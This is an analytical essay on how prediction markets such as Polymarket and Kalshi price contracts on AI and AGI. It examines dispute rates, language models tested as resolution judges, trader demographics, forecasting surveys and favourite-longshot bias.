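Defending Polymarket, a spokeswoman said such cases are rare and only 0.2% of its contracts trigger a UMA vote, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports 558 disputes among the 140,582 events in Polymarket's records up to 27 October 2025, or 0.4%. UMA's *Managed Proposers* gives a rate of about 1.3%. The figures differ because they count different things. An outcome needs two objections to reach a vote, so votes are rarer than disputes, and UMA's figure covers everything its system handles, including requests from outside Polymarket.

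The share of money affected is much larger. Bloomberg found, according to Outlook Money, that UMA votes settled 230 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, and that these had drawn over $1 billion in trading. Sacra estimates that all trading on Polymarket in May totaled $8.9 billion. The comparison is loose because trading in the disputed contracts took place over more than one month, but contested cases clearly involved far more than 0.2% of the money. This would be expected if people mostly object when they have a lot to lose. The count of all contracts also includes many on football scores and the hourly price of bitcoin, where there is little to dispute.

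Nobody seems to have published a dispute rate for AI contracts. Wen and colleagues sorted the disputes by subject and found that 31.5% were about sports, 20.4% about politics and 16.7% about cryptocurrency. These are shares of all disputes, so they don't show that a sports contract is more likely to be disputed. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the same three subjects made up 90.5% of the money traded. All other subjects, including technology, made up 9.5% of the money but 31.4% of the disputes, so disputes per dollar traded were about four times as common there as in the three big subjects. This may be partly because smaller subjects have more contracts for each dollar. The two studies also cover different periods and may have defined the categories differently. The evidence is weak, but it doesn't support the idea that AI contracts are less prone to disputes than average.

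Wen and colleagues found that language models could predict disputes only slightly better than chance from the wording of an event's rules. They gave four models the rules of 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones, without saying which were which. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and caught only a third of the disputes. The researchers concluded that disputes come mainly from developments outside the text, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation.

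That conclusion is somewhat too strong. GPT-4o was right only 40% of the time, which is too far below half to be bad luck with 1,098 events. It predicted disputes for 46% of the undisputed events and 26% of the disputed ones, so reversing its answers would have produced better predictions than Claude's. The text evidently contained some signal that GPT-4o interpreted the wrong way round. One possibility is that it predicted disputes when rules were long and full of exceptions, but such rules leave people less to argue about.

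Still, a question can seem clear until people disagree about whether an event fits its wording. The outcome of one Polymarket contract, with over $200 million in trading, depended on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers that some traders considered a suit and others didn't. UMA's voters chose "No".

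### Language models as judges

Anonymous voters may be untrustworthy and staff may be slow, so a language model might be a more consistent judge. Two studies from 2026 tried using models released in 2025 or earlier as judges.

Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket events that had reached a final outcome. They gave the models the rules and told them to search only for information from before the ruling. They asked each model three times and used the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final outcome in 232 cases, or 89.6%. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nearly as well, while a search version of GPT-4o matched 71.4%. Qwen gave the same answer all three times in 96% of cases.

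These are good results, but they measure agreement with the final outcome, which could itself be wrong. If UMA's voters got a case wrong, a model that got it right was marked wrong, so the 27 cases in which DeepSeek disagreed could include its mistakes, theirs or both. The date restriction was only an instruction in the prompt, and a model with web access may have found reports of the ruling. Many of the disputes may also have been easy, for instance because someone had proposed an outcome too early.

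Kota tested three models on 1,189 questions, comparing their answers with outcomes decided by Kalshi's staff. Most of the questions had probably never been in dispute. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model called GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results tables. All three received the same search results, with a cut-off date. When they voted independently, with more confident votes given more weight, their combined answer was right 83.4% of the time. Answering "No" to every question would have been right 59% of the time.

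The judge was right on 93% of sports questions and 91% of election questions, but on only 58% of the 50 questions about companies and 60% of the 10 about science and technology. AI contracts would most naturally belong in those last two categories. The samples are small, but a judge with that error rate on company questions would be of little use for deciding whether OpenAI had announced AGI.

Some mistakes came from treating missing information as evidence. All three models concluded that the actor Glen Powell hadn't hosted *Saturday Night Live* because the search results didn't mention that he had. For a question about whether the S&P 500 share index had passed 6,700 points, the results contained only old forecasts, and the models took the lack of later figures as evidence that it had not. One model, asked whether the word "Star" appeared on a Taylor Swift album, invented a performer called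 Star and decided that the question was about them. The models also shared a bias towards caution. They worked out that planned cuts to the health programme Medicaid would probably pass a threshold, but all answered "No" because no source in the packet confirmed that the bill had become law.

Such shared errors limit how accurate a panel of models can be. If three models were each right 82% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. The actual vote was right 82.9% of the time, barely better than one model alone, because the models tended to fail on the same questions.

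Kota also had the models read each other's reasoning and reconsider. Accuracy fell to 76%, which Kota attributes to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. The study's counts don't support this explanation, because reconsidering turned 45 correct answers into wrong ones and 43 wrong answers into correct ones, a net loss of two out of 3,567. Most of the drop must have occurred before the models saw each other's arguments, perhaps because the prompts were different.

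On the 563 questions where all three models agreed and were highly confident, they were right 97.9% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. An exchange could let models settle questions where they agree with high confidence and send the rest to human judges. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes about dates and missing evidence. But if a contract doesn't define AGI, they would still have no definition to apply, and if they disagreed, the same token holders or staff would have to decide.

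### What a possible dispute does to the price

In a vague contract, the forecast of the ruling can make up most of the price. Let d be the chance of a contested case, p the chance of "Yes" in clear cases, and v the chance of "Yes" if the case is contested. Then

price = (1 − d) × p + d × v.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI is announced has a 30% chance of being contested (d = 0.30). The chance that it resolves Yes is 5% if the outcome is clear (p = 0.05) and 40% if it is contested (v = 0.40). Clear cases contribute 0.70 × 0.05, or 3.5 cents, to the price, and contested cases contribute 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 cents. The price is therefore 15.5 cents, with more than three-quarters of it coming from contested cases.

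The price can also move without any news about AI. If UMA's voters rejected a loosely worded claim in an unrelated contract, traders might lower v from 0.40 to 0.10, and the price would fall to 6.5 cents. Someone who uses the contract to track AI progress would see the odds drop by more than half and find no technical reason for it.

Two exchanges with identical rules can still differ in v because different people do the judging. Where the exchange can split the dollar, v is the average payout in contested cases, so a settlement like Cardi B's counts as 0.26. With d at 0.30, a v of 0.40 on Polymarket and 0.13 on Kalshi would produce a gap of 8 cents. Their OpenAI contracts had a gap that wide in June 2026, though stale quotes probably explain much of it. A trader who buys "Yes" on one exchange and "No" on the other therefore takes on risk from differences in judging as well as differences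 in the rules.

Once the event has happened and only the ruling is in doubt, d is close to 1 and the price is v. This was the case in August for Polymarket's 2026 olympiad contract.

### Testing the platforms' defence on AI questions

Polymarket and UMA point to the low number of votes and say they are tightening the process. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called dispute resolution "messy" in March 2026 and said fixes were coming. By UMA's count, the whitelist of proposers had already cut incorrect proposals by 59% and disputes by 68% in its first month, compared with August 2025. The number of contracts going to a vote later rose again, but trading grew too, so the rate may not have risen as much.

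A whitelist keeps out careless and premature proposers. That should help with AI contracts that have a definite answer, such as the monthly leaderboard contracts. Once the rules specify the site, the minute to check it and the tie-break, a proposer has little left to interpret, even though UMA uses a question about the "best AI model" as its example of a complex request. For these contracts d is probably small, and the defence works well. Experience doesn't help a proposer decide whether Altman's joke was an announcement.

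Clarifications could help more. Suppose Polymarket announced that remarks in interviews don't count, and this turned two-thirds of the contested cases in the earlier example into a clear "No". Clear announcements would still contribute 3.5 cents to the price, but contested ones would contribute only 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 cents. The price would fall from 15.5 cents to 7.5. Later traders would have a clearer contract, but the exchange's decision would wipe out about half the value of existing "Yes" shares. Polymarket could avoid this by clarifying the rules before anyone trades, but it can't foresee every remark.

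According to OpenZeppelin's audit, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also resolve one of the newer contracts directly. This partly answers the complaint that the company leaves its hardest decisions to strangers, but it would also make Polymarket more like Kalshi, where traders have to trust one company's judgement.

The low dispute rate is least reassuring for contracts on AGI. If OpenAI says nothing that resembles an announcement before the deadline, the contract will presumably resolve "No" without an objection and count as a clean resolution, even though its rules were never applied to a difficult case. Suppose that only 5% of such contracts end in a dispute (d = 0.05), and that the chance of a "Yes" resolution is 2% without a dispute (p = 0.02) and 40% with one (v = 0.40). The price would be 3.9 cents, and slightly more than half of that, 2 cents, would come from the disputed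 5%.

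## Whether a narrow set of traders biases the price

Before an AI contract resolves, its price depends on the beliefs and budgets of the people who trade it. Most of them are probably young men, and critics argue that such a group can't give a reliable forecast. Elections provide the best test of this claim because researchers can compare detailed trading records with the results. In 2024, a very unrepresentative group of traders on Kalshi forecast the presidential race better than the leading poll-based models. But some of the likely reasons for their success don't apply to AGI contracts.

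### Who uses these sites

The most detailed figures come from Crane and Strumpf, who studied anonymised records that Kalshi supplied from its election markets for 4 October to 5 November 2024. About 86% of the traders were male, and men accounted for 97% of the money traded. Crane and Strumpf had to infer each trader's sex, and had no estimate for 20% of them. Just over half the traders were under 30, compared with a fifth of voting-age US citizens.

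Surveys from 2026 suggest that prediction markets still appeal mostly to young men. The American Institute for Boys and Men reports that 26% of young men had used a sports-betting, fantasy-sports, prediction-market or gambling site in the previous six months, compared with 14% of the public. Ipsos' *Americans view prediction markets as closer to gambling* (2026) describes the poll, which covered 2,363 US adults. Only 41% of the prediction-market users said their main reason was to make money. Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 4.20.26* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 49% of men aged 18 to 44 had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about prediction markets, while 70% of women aged 45 or over had heard nothing.

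Polymarket's public records show trades but not the traders' age or sex. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks in May and June. The typical account made 46 trades, with an average value of $6.50, and placed about three-quarters of them on one topic. Pew found these accounts through ten busy events, so it would have missed anyone who trades only in small markets, such as the one on AGI.

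Comparable figures for Metaculus and Manifold are hard to find, and nobody seems to have published the ages, jobs or opinions of people who trade AI contracts on any site. The only evidence is indirect, such as the fact that Manifold's largest olympiad market grew out of an argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano, so many of its traders had probably read both men.

### How Kalshi's election traders bet

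Crane and Strumpf compared forecasts of the presidential race over the final month of the campaign, using Brier scores averaged across days. Four markets without a tight limit on stakes scored between 0.166 (Polymarket) and 0.185 (Kalshi). The three poll-based models did worse. Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin scored 0.241, and FiveThirtyEight and The Economist both scored 0.252. In the seven battleground states, Kalshi scored 0.182, The Economist 0.213 and FiveThirtyEight 0.230. The gap between Kalshi and FiveThirtyEight was smaller in the nineteen Senate races, where they scored 0.090 and 0.094.

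Kalshi gave Donald Trump better odds than the models did, even though its money came mostly from places that favoured Kamala Harris. Weighted by dollars traded, the average trader's home zip code voted only 28% Republican. Critics had said before the election that markets favoured Trump because their users did, but if people had simply bet on their neighbourhood's candidate, Kalshi's price would have leaned towards Harris.

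To see whether politics affected people's bets, Crane and Strumpf counted each trader as partly Republican and partly Democratic, according to the local vote. Someone in a zip code that voted 80% for Trump counted as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. They then compared how much money each side put on Republican outcomes.

| Trades made | Share of traders | Share of money traded | Republican side's money on Republican outcomes | Democratic side's money on Republican outcomes |
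|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 31.6% | 24.7% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 57.4% | 50.5% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 56.2% | 51.6% |
| More than 100 | 5.3% | 93.3% | 64.0% | 64.1% |

Local politics made a difference of about seven percentage points among people who traded ten times or fewer, and no measurable difference among those who traded more than 100 times. Most zip codes are politically mixed, so this method understates how partisan casual traders were. In places that voted more than 75% for one party, the difference was 31 points for people with one trade and 37 points for those with two to ten, but still close to zero for the heaviest traders.

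In the presidential market, people who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris. They may have been expressing support or may have liked the cheaper contract. Across all election markets, these one-time traders lost 56 cents per dollar, while traders with more than 5,000 trades gained 1.5 cents. Since the one-time traders supplied only about a thousandth of the money, their bets had little effect on the price.

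Crane and Strumpf conclude that financial incentives can substitute for a representative crowd. They argue that the price stayed accurate because most of the money belonged to traders whose positions did not reflect their political views.

### What one election can establish

Trump won, so forecasters who gave him a higher chance got better scores. On average, the four markets put his chances at 57% to 60% and the models at 50% or 51%. If Trump wins, a constant forecast of 57% scores (1 − 0.57)² = 0.185, and a constant 50% scores 0.25. This difference in average forecasts explains nearly all of the markets' advantage. If Harris had won, 57% on Trump would have scored 0.325, and the models would have looked better. The state and Senate results add less evidence than the same number of independent results would because, as Crane and Strumpf acknowledge, a national swing affects all of them.

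Crane and Strumpf also examined betting in New York, where the favourite won every presidential election but one from 1884 to 1940. They matched 80 bettors named in newspapers in 1900 to census records. All were men, 44% were bankers or brokers, and their median age was 41. They were unrepresentative in a very different way from Kalshi's traders, and they also seem to have forecast well. This is limited evidence, because newspapers presumably named the most prominent bettors, and the records don't show how each man's politics affected his bets over time.

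The win rate of frequent traders is also weaker evidence of fair prices than it looks. Crane and Strumpf found that people with more than 5,000 trades bought presidential contracts at an average price of 51.8 cents and won 50.8% of the time, and they take this match as a sign that the prices were fair. But most of these people's money came from traders who bought both sides, and for them such a match is almost automatic. Someone who buys one Trump contract at 57 cents and one Harris contract at 43 cents pays 50 cents on average and wins exactly one of the two, as would someone who bought them at 90 cents and 10 cents.

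Buying both sides also helps to explain why heavy traders showed no partisan lean. Traders who did so supplied about four-fifths of the money from people with more than 100 trades. They were trying to buy low and sell high, and had no particular stake in either candidate. Heavy traders who mostly bought one side still tended to share their neighbours' politics, with a partisan difference of about five points, rising to 20 points in strongly partisan places.

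Kalshi's traders may not have worked out the price themselves, either. Kalshi's odds stayed close to those on Polymarket and at British bookmakers, and Crane and Strumpf say they can't tell from their data where the price first formed. A trader can keep one exchange accurate by copying another. Traders in a contract on when a company will announce AGI have few other markets to copy, and those are also small.

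Kalshi has a commercial interest in these findings. Anyone can check the accuracy comparison, which uses published prices and forecasts, but the findings about who traded and why depend on records that Kalshi selected and provided.

### When stakes are small

The PredictIt exchange limited each trader to $850 per contract, so its data give some idea of what happens when well-funded traders can't dominate. Crane and Strumpf obtained records of 962 people who traded its 2016 contract on Trump against Hillary Clinton, including party registration for some. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, and registered Democrats put 36%. Only 239 traders were registered with either major party, so the estimate is rough. It also isn't directly comparable with the Kalshi figures, which use neighbourhoods instead of individuals.

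Some of the PredictIt traders were not betting on the result they wanted. Clinton donors put a 31-percentage-point larger share on Trump than otherwise similar traders did. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as insurance against a result the donors feared.

In 2024 PredictIt's average price for Trump (53%) and its Brier score (0.219) both fell between those of the models and the other markets. Crane and Strumpf attribute this to PredictIt's $850 cap on each trader's stake, which prevents a few confident traders from outweighing many partisans. By this reasoning, the make-up of the crowd should matter even more on Metaculus, where nobody can stake anything.

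A small market can have the same effect without any cap. Polymarket's 2026 AGI contract drew only about $340 a day in roughly its first six months. A trader who was sure the price was wrong and wanted to stake $50,000 would have found almost nobody to take the other side.

Kalshi's thinly traded contracts on House districts fit this pattern. FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 there, better than Kalshi's 0.241, and Kalshi did better in only four of the 24 districts. A trader who bet on the model's forecasts against Kalshi's prices would have gained 58 cents per dollar before fees. Evidently too few traders came in the six days before the election to correct the prices, though in principle the chance of such a profit should have attracted them. Crane and Strumpf caution that the sample is too small to rule out an unusually bad week for Kalshi's prices.

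### How skewed participation becomes a skewed price

Crane and Strumpf's model treats the price as an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by money. If trader i stakes in proportion to λᵢ and believes the chance is qᵢ, and the true chance is q*, the error in the price is

B = Σλᵢ(qᵢ − q*) / Σλᵢ.

The formula has no term for whether traders resemble other people. The price can be right even if every trader is a 25-year-old man, as long as their errors cancel out when weighted by money. Adding thousands of traders with the same bias only makes the price settle more firmly on the wrong number, so a large market can still be wrong.

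Participant skew moves the price by approximately

distortion = selection gap × dependence of belief on type,

with both factors weighted by money. "Type" can be any characteristic, including party, age or outlook on AI.

Suppose AI optimists hold 80% of the money in a market but make up 50% of the reference group, the people whose views a balanced market would reflect. Optimists put the chance of an AGI announcement at 40%, and everyone else puts it at 10%. The price is 0.80 × 40 + 0.20 × 10 = 34 cents. If the money were split evenly between the two groups, the price would be 25 cents. The distortion is 9 cents, or (0.80 − 0.50) × (40 − 10).

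The price is 9 points too high only if the true chance is 25%. If the optimists are right and the true chance is 40%, the skewed price is 6 points too low and the balanced one is 15 points too low. The measured size of the distortion, and perhaps even its direction, would depend on the reference group, which for AI could be the public, machine-learning researchers or people with a good forecasting record.

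By the same arithmetic, well-informed neutral traders reduce the distortion from everyone else in proportion to their share of the money. If they believe the correct probability of 25% and supply 93% of the money, the share heavy traders supplied on Kalshi, the distortion shrinks from 9 cents to about 0.6. If they supply only 20%, it is still 7.2 cents.

The second factor may be larger for AI than it was for the election. A person who wants Harris to win can still think that Trump will, and the prospect of profit encourages them to bet on what they expect rather than what they want. But an AI optimist by definition expects rapid progress, so they will buy "Yes" even if they are betting only to make money.

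Enthusiasts may be more likely to look up an AGI contract, but their enthusiasm also gives sceptics an opportunity to sell them "Yes" at a high price. Without data on the traders' beliefs and budgets, nobody can say which side has more money.

### How forecasts of AI differ between groups

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a monthly survey that asks experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) about the future of AI. In April and May 2026, the panel answered a question about METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028. The median expert said 2030,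 and the median member of the public said 2037.

A contract on AI reaching that level by the end of 2028 would therefore be worth about 50 cents to the typical superforecaster and considerably less to the typical member of the public. The price would be higher in a market dominated by superforecasters than in one dominated by the public, even if both groups read the rules the same way.

The groups also differed in how many expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years: about 70% of superforecasters, 58% of experts and 42% of the public. In an election market, a trader's desire for an outcome is a reason to suspect that their bet is biased, but with AI it is harder to tell whether people expect fast progress because they welcome it or for some other reason.

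Experts and superforecasters largely agreed about the likelihood and timing of AGI. The median member of each group gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this would happen, the median forecast year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition of AGI required a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

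In July, Metaculus users gave a much earlier date, November 2030, for the first general AI system. Part of the difference must come from the definitions, and part may come from who answers. Separating the two would require asking both groups the same question.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The experts look better on AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, they gave an average probability of 24.6% to the advances that occurred, while superforecasters gave 9.7%.

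That comparison favours anyone who expects a lot of progress, because it counts only advances that happened. A person who gave 90% to every possible advance would have beaten both groups. Still, superforecasters were evidently too cautious about AI in 2022, and by 2026 their median dates were slightly earlier than the experts'. The participants and questions were different, so this is only a rough measure of how much superforecasters changed their minds. But it suggests that a reader can't correct AI prices by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points to account for who trades.

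Surveys of experts are also subject to selection bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists it among their limitations, along with framing effects and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Researchers who agree to answer questions about AGI every month may not be typical of researchers in general.

### Different people, same sources

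Age and sex are easy to count but only indirectly indicate what people know. The popular argument that crowds need diversity comes from James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, and Crane and Strumpf point out that he meant diversity of perspective and information. A retired teacher who learns about AI from the same three newsletters as a young programmer makes a market more demographically balanced without adding much information, while a second young programmer who works on data-centre construction might add a good deal.

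A standard result in statistics shows how much shared sources matter. If n people make forecasts with errors of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average has a typical error of

σ × √(r + (1 − r)/n).

If 100 traders are each typically wrong by 10 points and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by 1 point. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 7 points, and adding a million more traders of the same kind would barely reduce that.

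Groups that look different can make the same error. The panel also forecast the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure in April was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. For these forecasts to be right, progress would have had to almost stop for the rest of the year. Adding more members of the public to balance the panel would have made its forecast slightly worse.

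Crane and Strumpf's product of two factors doesn't measure an error like this. If optimists and sceptics, or men and women, all underestimate AI by the same amount, belief does not depend on type, so the distortion is zero even though B is not. Correcting the price requires a trader with different information and enough money to act on it.

### Who makes money on Polymarket

A few such people seem to exist on Polymarket. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram describes a study of 1.7 million accounts that traded from 2023 to 2025. About 3% of accounts made money persistently, and their trades predicted both later prices and final outcomes. The majority of users generated most of the trading but did not make prices more accurate, and their losses paid for the informed minority's profits.

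This agrees with Crane and Strumpf that a small group can keep prices accurate, but it complicates their method of judging traders' influence by the money they traded. If most of the volume on Polymarket comes from people who add no information, a breakdown of volume by age, sex or outlook may show little about who corrects the price.

Profits are even more concentrated than skill. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all gains. These winners tended to post offers and wait, while losing traders accepted the prices available. Three of the researchers said in an interview for Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026) that about 40% of users were in profit.

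Large profits don't prove skill. Akey and colleagues found only modest persistence from month to month and warned that it might reflect which accounts remained in the sample. The study that Gomez-Cram describes draws a firmer conclusion about skill, but *Wisdom of a Few?* (LeCompte, 2026) reports that only 44% of the traders that study classed as skilled remained so in data not used to identify them. That is still far above the 3% of accounts that originally qualified. Skilled traders and market makers, who offer to both buy and sell, together took just over 30% of profits, and much of the rest presumably went to people who were lucky.

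Frequent trading doesn't guarantee profit either. Among the accounts that Pew followed, the typical one with at least 1,000 trades lost about $140 in six weeks. A third of these accounts lost more than $1,000, while 27% gained that much. Many successful accounts are automated. Silverman, Popper and Patino found in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* that more than 100,000 Polymarket accounts had lost at least $1,000 since the start of 2025. A bot can detect inconsistent prices on two related contracts without knowing whether OpenAI is close to AGI.

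### Whether skilled traders bother with AI contracts

None of these studies seems to report how many skilled traders are active in AI markets, so the evidence is indirect. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) examined Polymarket trades from November 2022 to August 2026. The largest 1% of accounts made up 79.2% of participation by value, and the largest 1% of events drew 64% of the money. The remaining events averaged about $20,000 each. The AGI contract is therefore not unusually small for Polymarket, but results weighted by money will mostly reflect far busier markets.

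The researchers also compared what else people traded in October 2024 after backing only Trump or only Harris in September. Large Trump and Harris backers were more alike in how they spread their bets across subjects than small backers were. This difference appeared in four of six tests, but not in the two that weighted traders by money. The large backers also concentrated on fewer combinations of subjects. Their politics may have had less effect on their other trading, as Crane and Strumpf would expect, but traders who choose the same subjects may still hold different beliefs.

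Technology contracts do not look especially neglected by average size. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's totals work out to about $60,000 per technology contract, compared with $27,000 for sports, $29,000 for cryptocurrency and $225,000 for politics, though a few popular contracts probably raise the technology average. The bigger disadvantage is that there are few technology contracts, so traders have fewer chances to reuse a good pricing method than they do with football matches, where they can use one thousands of times. The data contain only 4,308 technology contracts, of which AI is just one part, compared with more than 321,000 on sports and 206,000 on cryptocurrency.

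Skilled traders can earn little from AGI contracts. By a rough calculation, a trader who took part in a tenth of the trading in Polymarket's 2026 contract, with an average advantage of 5 cents per dollar, would have made about $340 in half a year. The same share and advantage would have earned $25,000 in the June 2026 contract on the best AI model, which drew about $5 million. Leaderboard contracts like this one also recur every month, so traders can find out whether their methods work. Skilled traders are therefore more likely to correct a skewed crowd in these contracts than in other AI markets.

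*The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* found that betting prices on the Queen's Club tennis tournament were significantly less informative in years when it clashed with major football competitions. This suggests that prices become less informative when traders go elsewhere. It isn't clear whether the missing traders were experts or the casual bettors whose losses attract experts. AGI contracts also compete for traders' attention, with football every summer and with elections, cryptocurrency and AI leaderboards during the rest of the year.

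## Overpriced long shots and distant deadlines

Long shots are often overpriced, and even traders who study AI closely have little reason to correct them. Suppose a contract trades at 5 cents and the true chance is 3%. A trader can pay 95 cents for "No", which is worth 97 cents on average, but has to wait until the deadline for an average gain of 2 cents. If few traders do this, the price stays at 5 cents, and a newspaper that reports a 5% chance overstates it by two-thirds.

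Economists have documented this pattern in betting since the 1940s and call it favourite-longshot bias. Bets on unlikely outcomes (long shots) cost more than they are worth, and bets on likely ones (favourites) cost less. In a prediction market, each error implies the other. If a "Yes" contract worth 3 cents sells for 5, the matching "No" is worth 97 cents and sells for 95. The "Yes" buyer loses 40% of the stake on average, while the "No" buyer gains about 2%. Researchers usually report returns, so a large percentage loss on cheap contracts may mean that prices are off by only a cent or two.

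### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues used prices from 46,282 Kalshi contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025. For each contract, they took the last price before closing and, where available, the price at the same time on each of the ten previous days. People who paid 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average. Buyers lost less at higher prices, and those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit on average.

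Takers, who accept waiting offers, lost 31% on the average contract, and makers, who post them, lost 10%. Both averages can be negative, even though one trader's loss is another's gain before fees, because they count each contract equally, whatever its price. A buyer who loses 5 cents on a 5-cent contract has lost 100%, while the seller, who put up 95 cents, has gained about 5%.

A newspaper reader needs the error in points, which the researchers' regression for "Yes" contracts provides. Before fees, a "Yes" bought at P cents earned on average

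−1.74 + 0.034 × P cents.

Buyers at 5 cents lost about 1.6 cents per contract on average, so the event happened about 3.4% of the time. Buyers at 70 cents gained 0.6 cents, which corresponds to 70.6%. AI contracts presumably belong to the study's "Other" category, where the same calculation gives 2.9% and 71.3%. A straight line fits badly at the lowest prices, where it implies probabilities below zero.

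Part of the loss on the cheapest contracts may be mechanical, because Kalshi's prices in these data were whole cents, with a minimum of 1. A buyer who pays 1 cent for a contract on an event with a one in 500 chance loses 80% on average. Such a loss is weak evidence of poor judgement, and the effect matters mostly for contracts at 1 or 2 cents.

### Polymarket and the choice of average

On Polymarket, both the size and the direction of the bias depend on how researchers average the data. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts to calculate what each purchase would have earned, ignoring fees, if the buyer had held it until resolution.

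| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents (95% confidence interval) | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% (−47.0% to +8.3%) | +0.83% |
| Each contract | −6.3% (−8.4% to −4.2%) | +0.28% |
| Each event, with its related contracts grouped | +4.1% (+1.3% to +6.9%) | +0.39% |

The largest loss is also the least certain, because its interval includes zero. A few big bets can swing that average a long way.

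Whether buyers gain or lose on average can depend on how the contracts are weighted. Suppose there are 100 events with one contract each, and ten races with 25 candidates and a contract on each candidate. Every contract costs 5 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Six of the 100 single contracts pay out, so their buyers gain 20%. Each race has one winner, so a full set of candidates costs $1.25 and pays $1, a loss of 20%. If each of the 350 contracts counts equally, 16 pay out and buyers lose about 9%. If each of the 110 events counts equally, buyers gain about 16%, because 100 of the events are single contracts. If buyers put nine-tenths of their money into the races, they lose 16 cents per dollar.

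Long shots on Polymarket also tended to have worse returns in events with many contracts and in the events that attracted the most money. Counting contracts equally, long shots lost 34% in events with more than 25 contracts and 2% in events with only one. The relationship is uneven, since they gained 40% in events with two to five contracts. A monthly contract on which company has the best AI model resembles the races, because it lists many companies that can't all win. A lone contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI is closer to the single contracts, where the evidence of overpricing is much weaker.

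The loss per contract is also less certain than its narrow interval suggests. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only contracts scheduled to close at least 90 days before their data ended, the loss per contract became a gain of 31%, while the loss per dollar grew to 24%. A 1-cent contract that pays out returns 9,900%, so a modest change in which contracts are included can have a large effect on the return per contract.

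Long shots on technology contracts lost 20.7% with each contract counted equally (interval −35.7% to −5.6%) and 18.9% per dollar (−42.3% to +4.5%). Contracts at 90 cents or more gained about 0.8% by either measure. These figures, from about 3,650 resolved contracts on all kinds of technology, are the nearest available for AI. The long-shot losses imply that a contract priced at 5 cents has a true chance of about 4%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe give no figure for technology with related contracts grouped. Grouping them might shrink or reverse the loss, as it did for Polymarket as a whole.

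### Why people overpay

One explanation is that people misjudge small probabilities. Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which the average trader's belief is

q + β × (0.5 − q),

where q is the true chance and β measures how far beliefs lean towards 50%. Their preferred value of β is 0.09, which turns a true 3% into a belief of about 7% and a true 70% into 68%. Some such lean was necessary to fit the data. If traders had disagreed but been right on average, makers should have earned their best returns on cheap contracts, and on Kalshi they lost money on them.

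The Polymarket data fit this explanation less well. If people mainly misjudge extreme probabilities, the largest errors should be at the extremes, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found them in the middle of the range. Contracts priced at around 35 cents paid out about 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those at around 60 cents about 7 points more often. Below 10 cents, the error was never much more than half a point. Long shots in sports didn't lose money on average, which is a problem for any explanation based on a general human bias.

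Buyers may also know the odds are poor but enjoy the chance of a large payoff, as with a lottery ticket. Some accounts repeatedly buy long shots. The 10% of accounts that had favored them most in the past made 27% of the next month's purchases below 10 cents. But they lost 22 cents per dollar, only slightly more than the 20 cents other accounts lost, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on a distinct group of gamblers. It would be harder to rule out a mild taste for large payoffs shared by most traders.

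Prices can also be too high because traders disagree. If the true chance of an event is 2%, nobody can underestimate it by more than two points, but an enthusiast can overestimate it by thirty. Enthusiasts also need less money, since at 5 cents each, $1 buys 20 "Yes" contracts, while the other side has to put up $19. This explanation seems the most relevant to AGI, on which opinions vary widely, although nobody has tested it on AI contracts.

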